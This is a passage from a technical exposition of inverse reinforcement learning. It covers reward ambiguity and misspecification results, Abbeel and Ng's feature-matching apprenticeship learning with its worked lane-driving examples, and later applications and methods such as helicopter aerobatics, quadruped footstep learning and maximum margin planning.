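If the reward may depend on the move from one state to the next, there is a recipe for producing rewards that fit equally well. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied what a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Then increase the reward for every move from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ by

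$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole trip, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it one step later. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state $s_0$ and not on the policy. The returns of all policies therefore shift by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

On the two-lane road, let $\gamma=0.9$ and let the first reward pay 1 for every step that ends in the right lane. Setting $\Phi(\text{left})=0$ and $\Phi(\text{right})=20$ gives the second reward:

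| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 |
| Left to right | 1 | 19 |
| Right to right | 1 | −1 |
| Right to left | 0 | −20 |

Suppose two drivers discount future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The first gets a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the right lane. The second gets 19 for moving into that lane, −1 for each step spent staying there, and −20 for moving out. If they start on the left, moving right and staying there is worth $1/(1-0.9)=10$ to the first driver and $19 - 0.9/(1-0.9) = 10$ to the second. If they start on the right, the first driver gets 10 for staying and 0 for leaving for good, while the second gets −10 for staying and −20 for leaving. Both drivers therefore prefer to keep right, by the same margin of 10.

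Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies whatever the dynamics. If the dynamics are known, reward can also be redistributed among the states an action might lead to, as long as the expected reward stays the same. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of rescaling, potential shaping and this redistribution turns one into the other. An optimal policy reveals even less about the reward than a full ranking does, because it doesn't show which of two inferior policies is worse.

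How much this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward is used. Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the standard models of the expert, the ambiguity is harmless if the learner uses the reward in the environment where it was inferred. They found no such guarantee if the environment changes.

### Keeping every reward that fits

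Instead of choosing one reward by an extra preference, the learner can return all of them. In terms of occupancy measures, the feasible reward set is

$$\mathcal R(\rho_E)=\Big\{\, r :\; \sum_{s,a}\rho_E(s,a)\,r(s,a)\;\ge\;\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)\ \text{ for every policy } \pi \Big\}.$$

Each rival policy contributes one linear inequality, so checking whether a given reward belongs to the set is a linear programme. Keeping the whole set avoids an arbitrary choice of one reward, but the set is hard to use. *Reward Compatibility (2025)* points out that the set is infinite, so no algorithm can list it, and that membership is all or nothing, so a reward under which the expert is almost optimal is rejected just like one under which the expert is terrible. The paper therefore grades rewards by how far the expert is from optimal under them.

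Missing data causes another difficulty. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) considers a learner that has only a fixed set of recordings. If the recordings miss at least one state at every step, the only rewards certain to be compatible with the behaviour are almost constant.

The definition also assumes an optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace this expert with several imperfect ones. For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares a bound $\varepsilon_k$ on how far that person falls short of the best possible policy. A reward is feasible if it respects every bound:

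$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a) \;-\; \sum_{s,a}\rho_k(s,a)\, r(s,a)\;\le\;\varepsilon_k \qquad\text{for all } k.$$

The rewards must be non-negative and sum to 1, which fixes their scale. Each additional demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink.

Kim and colleagues gave two ways for it to converge on the rewards that suit the true optimal policy. The demonstrators, or a mixture of them, can come close to optimal behaviour, or they can all be poor in different ways, so that each wrong reward is excluded by at least one demonstrator's declared bound. They tested the second case on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The truly optimal policy's shortfall under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With a method that modelled the demonstrators as noisily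 optimal, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

These results depend on the declared bounds. Suppose a driver makes a single choice between two lanes and goes right 80% of the time, and the two lanes' rewards sum to 1. With a bound of 0.1, the feasible rewards for the right lane run from 0.4375 to 0.75. If the driver cares only about the right lane, their shortfall is 0.2, so this bound excludes their true reward. With a bound of 0.3, the same recordings make everything from 0.3125 to 1 feasible. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. The feasible set also still contains the constant reward, so they select the reward in the set that most favours the average demonstrator over a policy assumed to be much worse.

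### An expert who makes mistakes

A declared bound is a judgement about how rational the demonstrator is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to make that judgement. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner observes only the policy $\pi = p(R)$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

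Any reward at all is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs $\pi$. For a driver who keeps right, the candidates include the following pairs:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else |
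| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else |

Behaviour that fits a reward and a competent planner also fits the negative of that reward and a planner that always achieves the opposite of its aims. For example, a competent driver who wants to arrive safely behaves identically to a driver who wants to crash but plans so badly that they always arrive safely. Observing the driver in more environments does not help, since both explanations predict the same behaviour there too.

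Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a learner that prefers simple explanations would favour these absurd ones. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running any compatible planner on its reward yields the policy, so a program for the pair cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each pair in the table can be built from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so it is close to that minimum. An explanation that people would find reasonable has to specify much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways someone's willingness to pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

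The third step is a conjecture, which they supported with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and with the order of questions. The problem of the negated pair does not depend on the conjecture. Turning $(p,R)$ into $(-p,-R)$ takes a couple of minus signs, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. Both results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short, because one could always design a language in which the right answer has the shortest code.

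Choosing a cautious policy does not avoid the problem either. If every reward between −1 and 1 remains possible, every policy has some reward under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss. Yet people routinely infer each other's goals and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and a learner would need them built in. Their proof allows every conceivable planner, so it does not show how few such assumptions would be enough.

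### A slightly wrong model of the expert

In practice, IRL algorithms assume a particular planner. The simplest assumption is an optimal expert. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, which gives the probability of each action as

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\; e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Better actions are more likely, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate asked how far a real expert can depart from such a model before the learner infers a reward with the wrong best policy. A model of optimal behaviour tolerates no departure. The Boltzmann model does much better: it recovers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Getting $\beta$ wrong does not even change the ranking of policies. A person with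 a systematic bias, who usually picks an inferior action in some situation, falls outside this guarantee.

They also found that the learner must know the discount factor and the dynamics exactly to be sure of inferring a reward with the right best policy. They expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this cannot be guaranteed. They measured the error in the reward by a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no bound below 0.5 holds for this error.

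The two drivers in the earlier table show how this happens. With $\gamma = 0.9$ both keep right, so a learner that assumes 0.9 may attribute either reward to a driver who keeps right. Suppose the driver's real discount factor is 0.99. Under the second reward, moving right and staying there is now worth $19 - 99 = -80$, against 0 for staying left, so a learner that inferred this reward would favour the left lane, which the driver avoids. With a larger potential, a smaller error in the discount factor can cause the same reversal. If $\Phi(\text{right})$ is above 100, the difference between 0.9 and 0.91 is enough to cause it.

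Errors in the dynamics have a similar effect through redistribution. Skalse and Abate give the example of a slippery grid, where an attempt to go right leads straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward assigns 1 to each outcome. Another assigns −1 to straight right and 2 to each diagonal. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid with no slipping, the first reward favours going right and the second penalises it.

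Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational driver with $\beta = 1$ values the right lane 0.01 more than the left. The driver chooses it 50.25% of the time, whereas a driver with the opposite preference would choose it 49.75% of the time. A learner would need about 150,000 observed choices to tell either driver from an indifferent one at 95% confidence. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size does not rule out such weak preferences, because a reward can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which makes it large without affecting behaviour.

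These are worst-case results, which a single pair of confusable rewards is enough to prove. Some of the pairs are strange, since few designers would propose a bonus of 19 for changing lanes. A learner restricted to rewards on a few plausible features might never consider such a reward. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards may avoid some of the failures, provided the true reward is still allowed. Their overview of the field also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of the expert caused large errors in the reward. Better models reduced these errors, so improving the model is worthwhile in practice. Skalse and Abate also proved exactly which departures from the Boltzmann model keep the error in the reward below a chosen threshold, although they concede that these conditions are hard to interpret.

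### Ways to narrow the answer

One response is to make stronger assumptions about the expert. Researchers have modelled people who avoid risk or who discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the present. Others have tried to learn the planner from data. Shah and colleagues did this in a separate step from learning the reward, and reported considerable difficulties in practice. Such models reduce known errors, but each adds an assumption that researchers cannot confirm from the recordings alone.

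Another reply is to collect different data. A reward that fits the expert by accident in one environment may fail in another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general framework for explaining why combining tasks or data sources reduces ambiguity. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a suitably noisy expert reveals the reward up to potential shaping, and observing experts under two sufficiently different dynamics can leave only an unknown constant. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the dynamics under which it watches the expert, within a fixed budget. These approaches address the ambiguity that remains when the learner has the right model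 of the expert. They do not separate goals from mistakes, because Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse planner fits the expert's behaviour in every environment.

The remaining option is to match the expert's performance without trying to recover the true reward, as Abbeel and Ng did. The learner then cannot distinguish the expert's mistakes from the expert's intentions, and may copy both.

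## Matching the expert's feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng started by restricting what the unknown reward could be. They assumed that it is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state,

$$R^*(s) = w^*\cdot\phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w^*_i\,\phi_i(s), \qquad 0 \le \phi_i(s) \le 1.$$

In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, and another might be 1 during a collision. The learner is given the features but not the weights $w^*$. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. The expert tries to maximise this reward but does not have to succeed.

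Under this assumption, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum, applied to the features the policy collects:

$$V(\pi) = w^*\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big].$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's feature expectations. Each of its $k$ entries is the average of one feature over the occupancy measure, divided by $1-\gamma$. Two policies with very different occupancy measures can have the same feature expectations, and then they have the same expected return under every reward that is linear in the features. But if every state-action pair has its own feature, every reward is linear in the features, and matching the feature expectations means matching the whole occupancy measure.

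### From close features to close performance

Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. For any admissible weights $w$,

$$\big|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E\big| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

The first step holds by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, because the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second step holds because a vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 also has length at most 1. The policy therefore performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert whatever the true weights are, so the learner does not need to find them.

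On the three-lane road with one choice per trip, let the features indicate the lane. The expert's feature expectations are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the learner's are (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), so the gap is (−0.2, −0.2, 0.4), with length 0.49. No reward with weights of length at most 1 can make the two drivers' expected rewards differ by more than that. The reward that reaches this maximum has weights proportional to the gap, so it penalises the left and middle lanes and favours the right. We can find it by subtracting one vector from the other, and kernel methods later applied the same subtraction to infinitely many features.

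### The max-margin loop and the projection method

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses such rewards to build up a list of policies:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations, by simulation if necessary.
2. Find the weights $w$, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin:
$$t = \max_{\|w\|_2\le 1}\;\min_j\; w\cdot\big(\mu_E-\mu(\pi_j)\big).$$
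3. Stop if $t \le \epsilon$.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, add it to the list and return to step 2.

Step 2 resembles Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories, but the limit on the length of $w$ makes it a quadratic programme instead of a linear one. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. One group is the expert's feature expectations, and the other is those of the learner's policies. The margin $t$ is the distance from $\mu_E$ to the nearest weighted average of the learner's points, and $w$ points from that average towards $\mu_E$.

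The projection method avoids the quadratic programme. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, the feature expectations of a running mixture of policies, and sets the weights to $\mu_E-\bar\mu$. It then finds the best policy for the reward with those weights and moves $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and the new policy's feature expectations.

On the three-lane road, both versions begin with weights proportional to (−0.2, −0.2, 0.4), and the best policy always takes the right lane. The nearest mixture of this policy and the initial one has lane frequencies of about (0.130, 0.173, 0.697), which are 0.040 from the expert's. The remaining gap is (−0.030, 0.027, 0.003), so the next reward is highest for the middle lane, although the expert uses that lane less than a third as often as the right. The weights depend on how the current mixture differs from the expert,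 and may have little to do with what the expert wants.

The best policy for this second reward always takes the middle lane. The max-margin version can now reweight all three policies. A mixture of one third the initial policy, three fifths "always right" and one fifteenth "always middle" matches the expert's frequencies exactly, so the algorithm stops. The projection method can only move along a line from its current point, and its distance from the expert falls more slowly, to 0.034 and then 0.028.

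The learner has to keep its earlier policies. If it compared the expert only with its latest policy, "always right" would lead to a reward for the middle lane, "always middle" would lead to a reward for the right lane, and the learner would alternate between the two policies forever.

### Turning the list into one policy

When the algorithm stops, for each admissible reward, at least one policy on the list comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert, but which one depends on the unknown weights. Abbeel and Ng suggested that a designer could inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one. The designer never has to examine more than $k+1$ of them, because Carathéodory's theorem implies that some $k+1$ policies are enough to form the mixture closest to the expert.

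The learner can instead use the mixture itself, by picking one policy at random before each trip, with the mixture's probabilities, and following it to the end. The resulting feature expectations are the weighted average of the individual policies' feature expectations. Choosing a new policy at every step would not have the same effect. With a fifty-fifty mixture of "keep left" and "keep right", for example, it would make the car swerve between lanes instead of staying in one lane for the whole trip.

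A single stochastic policy can replace the mixture. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) uses a construction by Syed, Bowling and Schapire that averages the policies' occupancy measures with the mixture's weights, then recovers a policy from the average using the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures. Suppose both drivers start in the middle lane. The combined policy moves left or right with equal probability. Once in the left lane, it stays there, because only the "keep left" driver ever visits that lane.

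### How many iterations and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most a number of iterations of order

$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}.$$

The proof rests on a right-angled triangle. Let $d$ be the distance from the current mixture $\bar\mu$ to $\mu_E$. The new policy is the best one for the reward $\mu_E-\bar\mu$, so it does at least as well as the expert under that reward. Its feature expectations therefore lie at least $d$ away from $\bar\mu$ in the direction of the expert. They may also lie off to the side, but by no more than $D=\sqrt{k}/(1-\gamma)$, the largest distance possible between any two policies' feature expectations. The sine of the angle between the new policy's direction and the expert's is then at most $D/\sqrt{D^2+d^2}$. The nearest point to the expert on the line to the new policy is at a distance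 of $d$ times this sine:

$$d_{\text{new}} \;\le\; d\,\frac{D}{\sqrt{D^2+d^2}} \;=\; d\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{k+(1-\gamma)^2d^2}}.$$

This point lies between the old mixture and the new policy, so it is also a valid mixture. While the distance $d$ is above $\epsilon$, each iteration multiplies it by at most a fixed factor below 1. Counting the iterations needed to get from $D$ down to $\epsilon$ gives the theorem. With 15 features and a tolerance of 10% of the maximum return, the factor is 0.99967 and the bound is about 11,000 iterations. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 iterations in their driving experiment.

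The second theorem takes into account that the learner has to estimate $\mu_E$ from recordings. To come within $\epsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2k}{\big(\epsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. Half of the tolerance covers the algorithm's stopping point and the other half covers the estimate. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples strays from its mean, gives the chance of a large error in one feature. All $k$ estimates have to be accurate together, and small errors in them can add up, which is where the factors of $k$ come from.

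With 15 features, $\gamma=0.99$, a tolerance of 10 out of a maximum return of 100, and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $3000 \times \ln 600$, or about 19,000 demonstrations. Unlike the bound of Rajaraman and colleagues for cloning, it does not depend on the number of states, because the learner only has to estimate $k$ feature averages from the demonstrations and can then find a policy with a solver that uses the known dynamics.

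For each driving style, however, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute demonstration, or 1,200 time steps. The theorem covers the worst case, in which a feature may be present throughout some trips and absent from others. A steady driver uses the lanes in similar proportions on every trip, and one long recording contains many encounters with other cars. One demonstration could therefore plausibly be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee this for a sample nearly that small.

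Zahavy and colleagues later noticed that the projection method is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm of 1956, which minimises a convex function over a convex set. Here the set consists of the feature expectations of all mixtures of policies, a polytope with up to $|\mathcal A|^{|\mathcal S|}$ corners. The function is half the squared distance to $\mu_E$, and its steepest downhill direction is $\mu_E-\bar\mu$, the reward in the projection method. At each step, Frank-Wolfe solves the decision process for that reward to find the corner furthest in this direction, so it never has to list all the corners.

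The standard analysis of Frank-Wolfe removes the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's iteration bound. In the 15-feature example, this lowers the bound from about 11,000 iterations to 6,000. Zahavy and colleagues obtained a larger improvement with "away steps", which directly reduce the weight of a policy that makes the mixture worse. After two steps of the projection method on the three-lane road, the initial policy still has 42% of the weight, although an exact match needs only 33%. An ordinary step can lower this share only by adding weight to another policy.

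With away steps, the number of iterations grows in proportion to $\log(1/\epsilon)$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, though the constant of proportionality depends on the shape of the polytope and can be large. Away steps gave a clear advantage in tests on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator. An estimate of $\mu_E$ from a few recordings may not match any possible policy, so Zahavy and colleagues also limit the learner's step along each line to keep it at a valid mixture.

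### The gridworld and the highway

Abbeel and Ng's first experiment used a 128 × 128 grid, divided into 64 blocks of 16 × 16 cells. Each block had one feature, which was 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. About a tenth of the blocks carried a positive reward. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its attempts led to a random move. When the learner knew $\mu_E$ exactly, the max-margin and projection versions converged at similar rates, with the projection version slightly faster.

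They then varied the number of demonstrations and compared the algorithm with three ways of copying actions. The first copied the expert's recorded action in any cell the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule throughout each block. One chose each action as often as the expert did there, and the other always took the expert's most frequent action. The block rules beat cell-by-cell copying when data were scarce, but they could not reach the expert's performance because the expert acts differently in different parts of a block. Feature matching approached the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. It needed fewer still when Abbeel and Ng specified which blocks had rewards.

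The comparison counts only demonstrations. Feature matching also had the true dynamics, an exact solver, and features in which the true reward was linear. The copying methods used none of these.

The highway experiment had no true reward. The car drove at 25 metres per second, faster than the rest of the traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. Five of the 15 features recorded the car's lane, counting each side of the road as a lane, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in that lane. One of the authors demonstrated five styles:

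- The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right.
- The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible.
- The nice right-lane driver left the road only to avoid other cars.
- The nasty right-lane driver stayed off the road on the right and came back to hit cars.
- The middle-lane driver ignored everyone else.

For each style, the authors chose one policy by inspection after 30 iterations. The table compares how often the teacher and the learner each collided and how often each used the teacher's most frequent lane. It also gives the weight on collisions in the reward that produced the chosen policy.

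| Style | Collisions: teacher, learner | Teacher's main lane: teacher, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0000, 0.0001 | Right: 0.598, 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 0.117, 0.133 | Right: 0.470, 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, nice | 0.000, 0.000 | Right: 0.706, 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Right lane, nasty | 0.060, 0.057 | Off-road right: 0.706, 0.733 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane | 0.060, 0.054 | Middle: 1.000, 1.000 | 0.009 |

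The weights make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee that they will. Both nice drivers have a negative weight on collisions, both nasty ones have a positive weight, and the driver who ignored other cars has a weight near zero. The worst match in the table is the nasty driver's choice of lane. The teacher divided the time almost equally between the middle and right lanes, whereas the learner spent 32% of its time in the middle and 58% on the right. That difference may not matter at all to somebody trying to hit cars, but the algorithm has no way to determine this. The result is still a judgement by the same people who gave the demonstrations and selected the policies.

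### When the features have the wrong scale

An error of 0.01 in collision frequency adds as much to the distance as an error of 0.01 in left-lane use. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argued that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee means little unless the features are scaled correctly from the start.

Their counterexample has two features, which can be illustrated with driving. Suppose the expert collects 1 unit of right-lane driving and no collisions, while the learner collects 1 unit of right-lane driving and 0.1 of collisions. If the reward is 1 per unit of right-lane driving and −1 per unit of collisions, the expert earns 1 and the learner earns 0.9. If the collision weight is −100 instead, the learner earns −9, although its distance from the expert in feature space is still 0.1.

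The theorem still holds, but it requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, so we have to divide the whole reward by 101. The expert then earns about 0.01 and the learner −0.09, a difference within the tolerance of 0.1. That tolerance is of little use when the expert's entire return is 0.01.

Neu and Szepesvári's own method also searches for reward weights, but it scores them by how closely the resulting policy agrees with the expert's actions. It adjusts the weights with natural gradients, which choose each step by its effect on the policy, so the scale of the features makes little difference. They compared the two methods on 10 × 10 grids with five features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps. The error was the squared difference between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities, averaged over the states the expert visited:

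| Features given to the learner | Natural gradients | Max-margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.005 | 0.047 |
| Linearly transformed | 0.000 | 0.070 |
| Perturbed with random noise | 0.016 | 0.247 |

The transformed features can still express the true reward exactly, so the higher error in that row comes from the changed geometry. The perturbed features can no longer express it exactly. The measure favours natural gradients, which minimise this error directly, whereas the 2004 max-margin algorithm tries to match the expert's returns and may do so with different actions. However, Neu and Szepesvári helped the max-margin method by scoring only its best policy from 100 iterations. The results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.148 for the max-margin method on the original features.

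### When the learner cannot match a feature

The convergence proof assumes that some mixture of policies reaches $\mu_E$. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered the case where none does. He interpreted the 2004 algorithm as a contest between a classifier, which learns to distinguish the expert from every policy found so far, and a learner, which uses the classifier's score as its reward and searches for a policy that the classifier will label as the expert's.

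His example is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the learner cannot learn how. The classifier may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. A learner trained to get stars may then score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human.

Suppose the human averages 0.8 for score and 0.5 for stars. The learner can either play normally, for (0.8, 0), or chase stars, for (0, 0.4). After it has learned to play normally, the remaining gap is (0, 0.5), so the next reward counts only stars and the best policy for it scores no points. A designer who deployed this latest policy would get the failure Christiano described. The mixture of the two policies that comes closest to the human's averages does better. It chases stars in a quarter of the games and averages (0.6, 0.1), which is a quarter less score than normal play. Giving up those points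 is a sensible hedge if the human cares about stars, but it has no benefit if only the score matters.

As a remedy, Christiano proposes that the human look at what the classifier has learned and change the demonstration. If the classifier recognises the human by the stars they collect, the human stops collecting them, and the classifier has to find another difference. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* generalises this to performing a task in a way that is easy to imitate. This may be hard when the difference is subtle, such as the typical shape of a path through the game. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano also suggests replacing the support vector machine with a neural network, which would let the classifier detect differences that no weighted sum of the given features can express.

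### The expert's level as a ceiling

A learner that matches $\mu_E$ exactly has the expert's value under every linear reward, so it can't do better than the expert under any of them. As Christiano points out in his Arbital essay, it also reproduces every quirk of the demonstration that the features can measure. On the three-lane road, "always right" beats the expert under the rewards (0, 0.5, 1). The algorithm finds this policy in its first iteration but gives it only 60% of the weight in the final mixture. Nothing in the algorithm's input justifies using "always right" alone, because that policy would be worse than the expert under a different reward. A designer who inspects the list of policies may still recognise the better one and keep it.

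If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, the learner can also do worse than the expert. Abbeel and Ng showed that the extra loss grows in proportion to the linear approximation's largest error in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of up to 0.01 per step can add up to 2 points to the learner's shortfall, out of a maximum return of 100.

### Helicopters and legged robots

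Feature matching soon moved from simulators to physical machines. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, used a reward with 24 features, most of them squared deviations from a target flight path and squared control inputs. They recorded a human pilot and ran the 2004 algorithm to find the weights, but its intermediate weights often produced controllers that were unsafe to fly. The team therefore chose the weights by hand, using the same idea as the algorithm. They compared the controller with the pilot, found the features that differed most, and raised or lowered those weights. For example, the first flip controller oscillated and the pilot's flips did not, so they increased the penalty on sudden changes in the controls.

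The helicopter completed the first autonomous flips and rolls at low speed, and two kinds of "funnel", a circle flown sideways with the helicopter steeply tilted. Over twelve circuits of one funnel, its typical position error was 1.5 metres, an accuracy that expert pilots can maintain for one or two circuits at most. Comparing features evidently helped to tune the reward, but people had to do the tuning.

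Even an expert struggles to demonstrate a complete sequence of good footsteps for a four-legged robot crossing rough ground. In *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng split the task into two levels, planning a path for the body and choosing footholds. The expert drew one body path across a training terrain and corrected 20 individual footsteps. The learner then looked for reward weights that scored the drawn path above other paths and each corrected foothold above the others within reach. Both levels could use the same weights because the reward for a body position was an average over nearby footholds.

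Collecting this advice took about ten minutes. With both kinds of advice, the robot crossed a harder terrain it had not trained on in 35 seconds. With footstep advice alone it took a roundabout route and needed 46 seconds, and with path advice alone or no learning it fell over. The team had earlier spent several weeks tuning controllers by hand, but none significantly outperformed the learned one. Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, likewise used a few demonstrations to infer the trade-offs between cost terms for a robotic car.

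In later helicopter work, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng abandoned the search for weights. They treated each demonstration as a noisy attempt at one intended flight path, possibly flown at an uneven pace. Their algorithm inferred this path from about five good attempts at a manoeuvre, and the reward penalised deviations from it. They then used data from the helicopter's own flights to improve the model of its dynamics, which reduced the position error in one airshow routine from 3.29 to 1.75 metres. The helicopter also landed safely with its engine off in all 25 attempts.

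The expert pilot agreed that the helicopter flew better than he had in his demonstrations. Feature matching does not reliably produce this improvement. If a pilot strays a metre to the left on one attempt and a metre to the right on the next, the average squared deviation is 1 square metre, and a learner that matches this feature has to stray as well. Combining the attempts into one path cancels the two errors. Combining works when there is one right path to follow, but a highway has no such path because the traffic differs on every trip.

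### Learning the features as well

Abbeel and Ng left open where good features should come from. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) returned to feature matching in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, using features that a neural network learns during training. A second network learns the successor features $\psi(s,a)$, the expected discounted sum of features from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy. It learns them from individual steps, because the expected sum from one step equals the current features plus $\gamma$ times the expected sum from the next.

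Averaging $\psi$ over starting states and the policy's actions gives $\mu(\pi)$, and the reward weights are again $w=\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$. The product $\psi(s,a)\cdot w$ then gives the value of each action under this reward without further training. The learner shifts its policy slightly towards actions with higher values and recomputes $w$, instead of solving for the best policy. Small steps also avoid the endless alternation between lanes without keeping a list of old policies. Any sufficiently small improvement under this reward brings the feature expectations closer to the expert's, whereas a jump to the best policy can overshoot.

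If the features depend only on the state, the demonstrations need not include the expert's actions, so video or motion-capture recordings can be used. Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated control tasks with a single demonstration each. Its average return, normalised across tasks, was 16% higher than that of its competitors, which included behavioural cloning and several adversarial methods. The inequality behind feature matching still applies only if the learned features can express the true reward. Jain and colleagues expected features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour to meet this condition, and supported this with experiments rather than a proof.

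## Margins and games against the worst reward

Feature matching does not select one of the many rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Maximum margin planning does, by searching for a reward under which the demonstration clearly beats every alternative. A game-theoretic approach instead trains the learner against the reward under which it performs worst relative to the expert.

### Making the demonstration win by a margin

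Many mobile robots have a perception system that reports slope, colour and vegetation, and a planner that finds the lowest-cost route across a map. Engineers usually converted the perception system's output into costs by hand. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) learned the costs from example routes.

Each example $i$ has its own map, start and goal. Let $\mu_i(\pi)$ be the features that route $\pi$ collects on map $i$, and let the loss $L_i(\pi)$ measure how far the route differs from the expert's, for instance by counting the cells it visits that the expert's does not. The weights $w$ should satisfy

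$$w\cdot\mu_i(\pi_E)+\zeta_i\;\ge\; w\cdot\mu_i(\pi)+L_i(\pi)\qquad\text{for every route }\pi.$$

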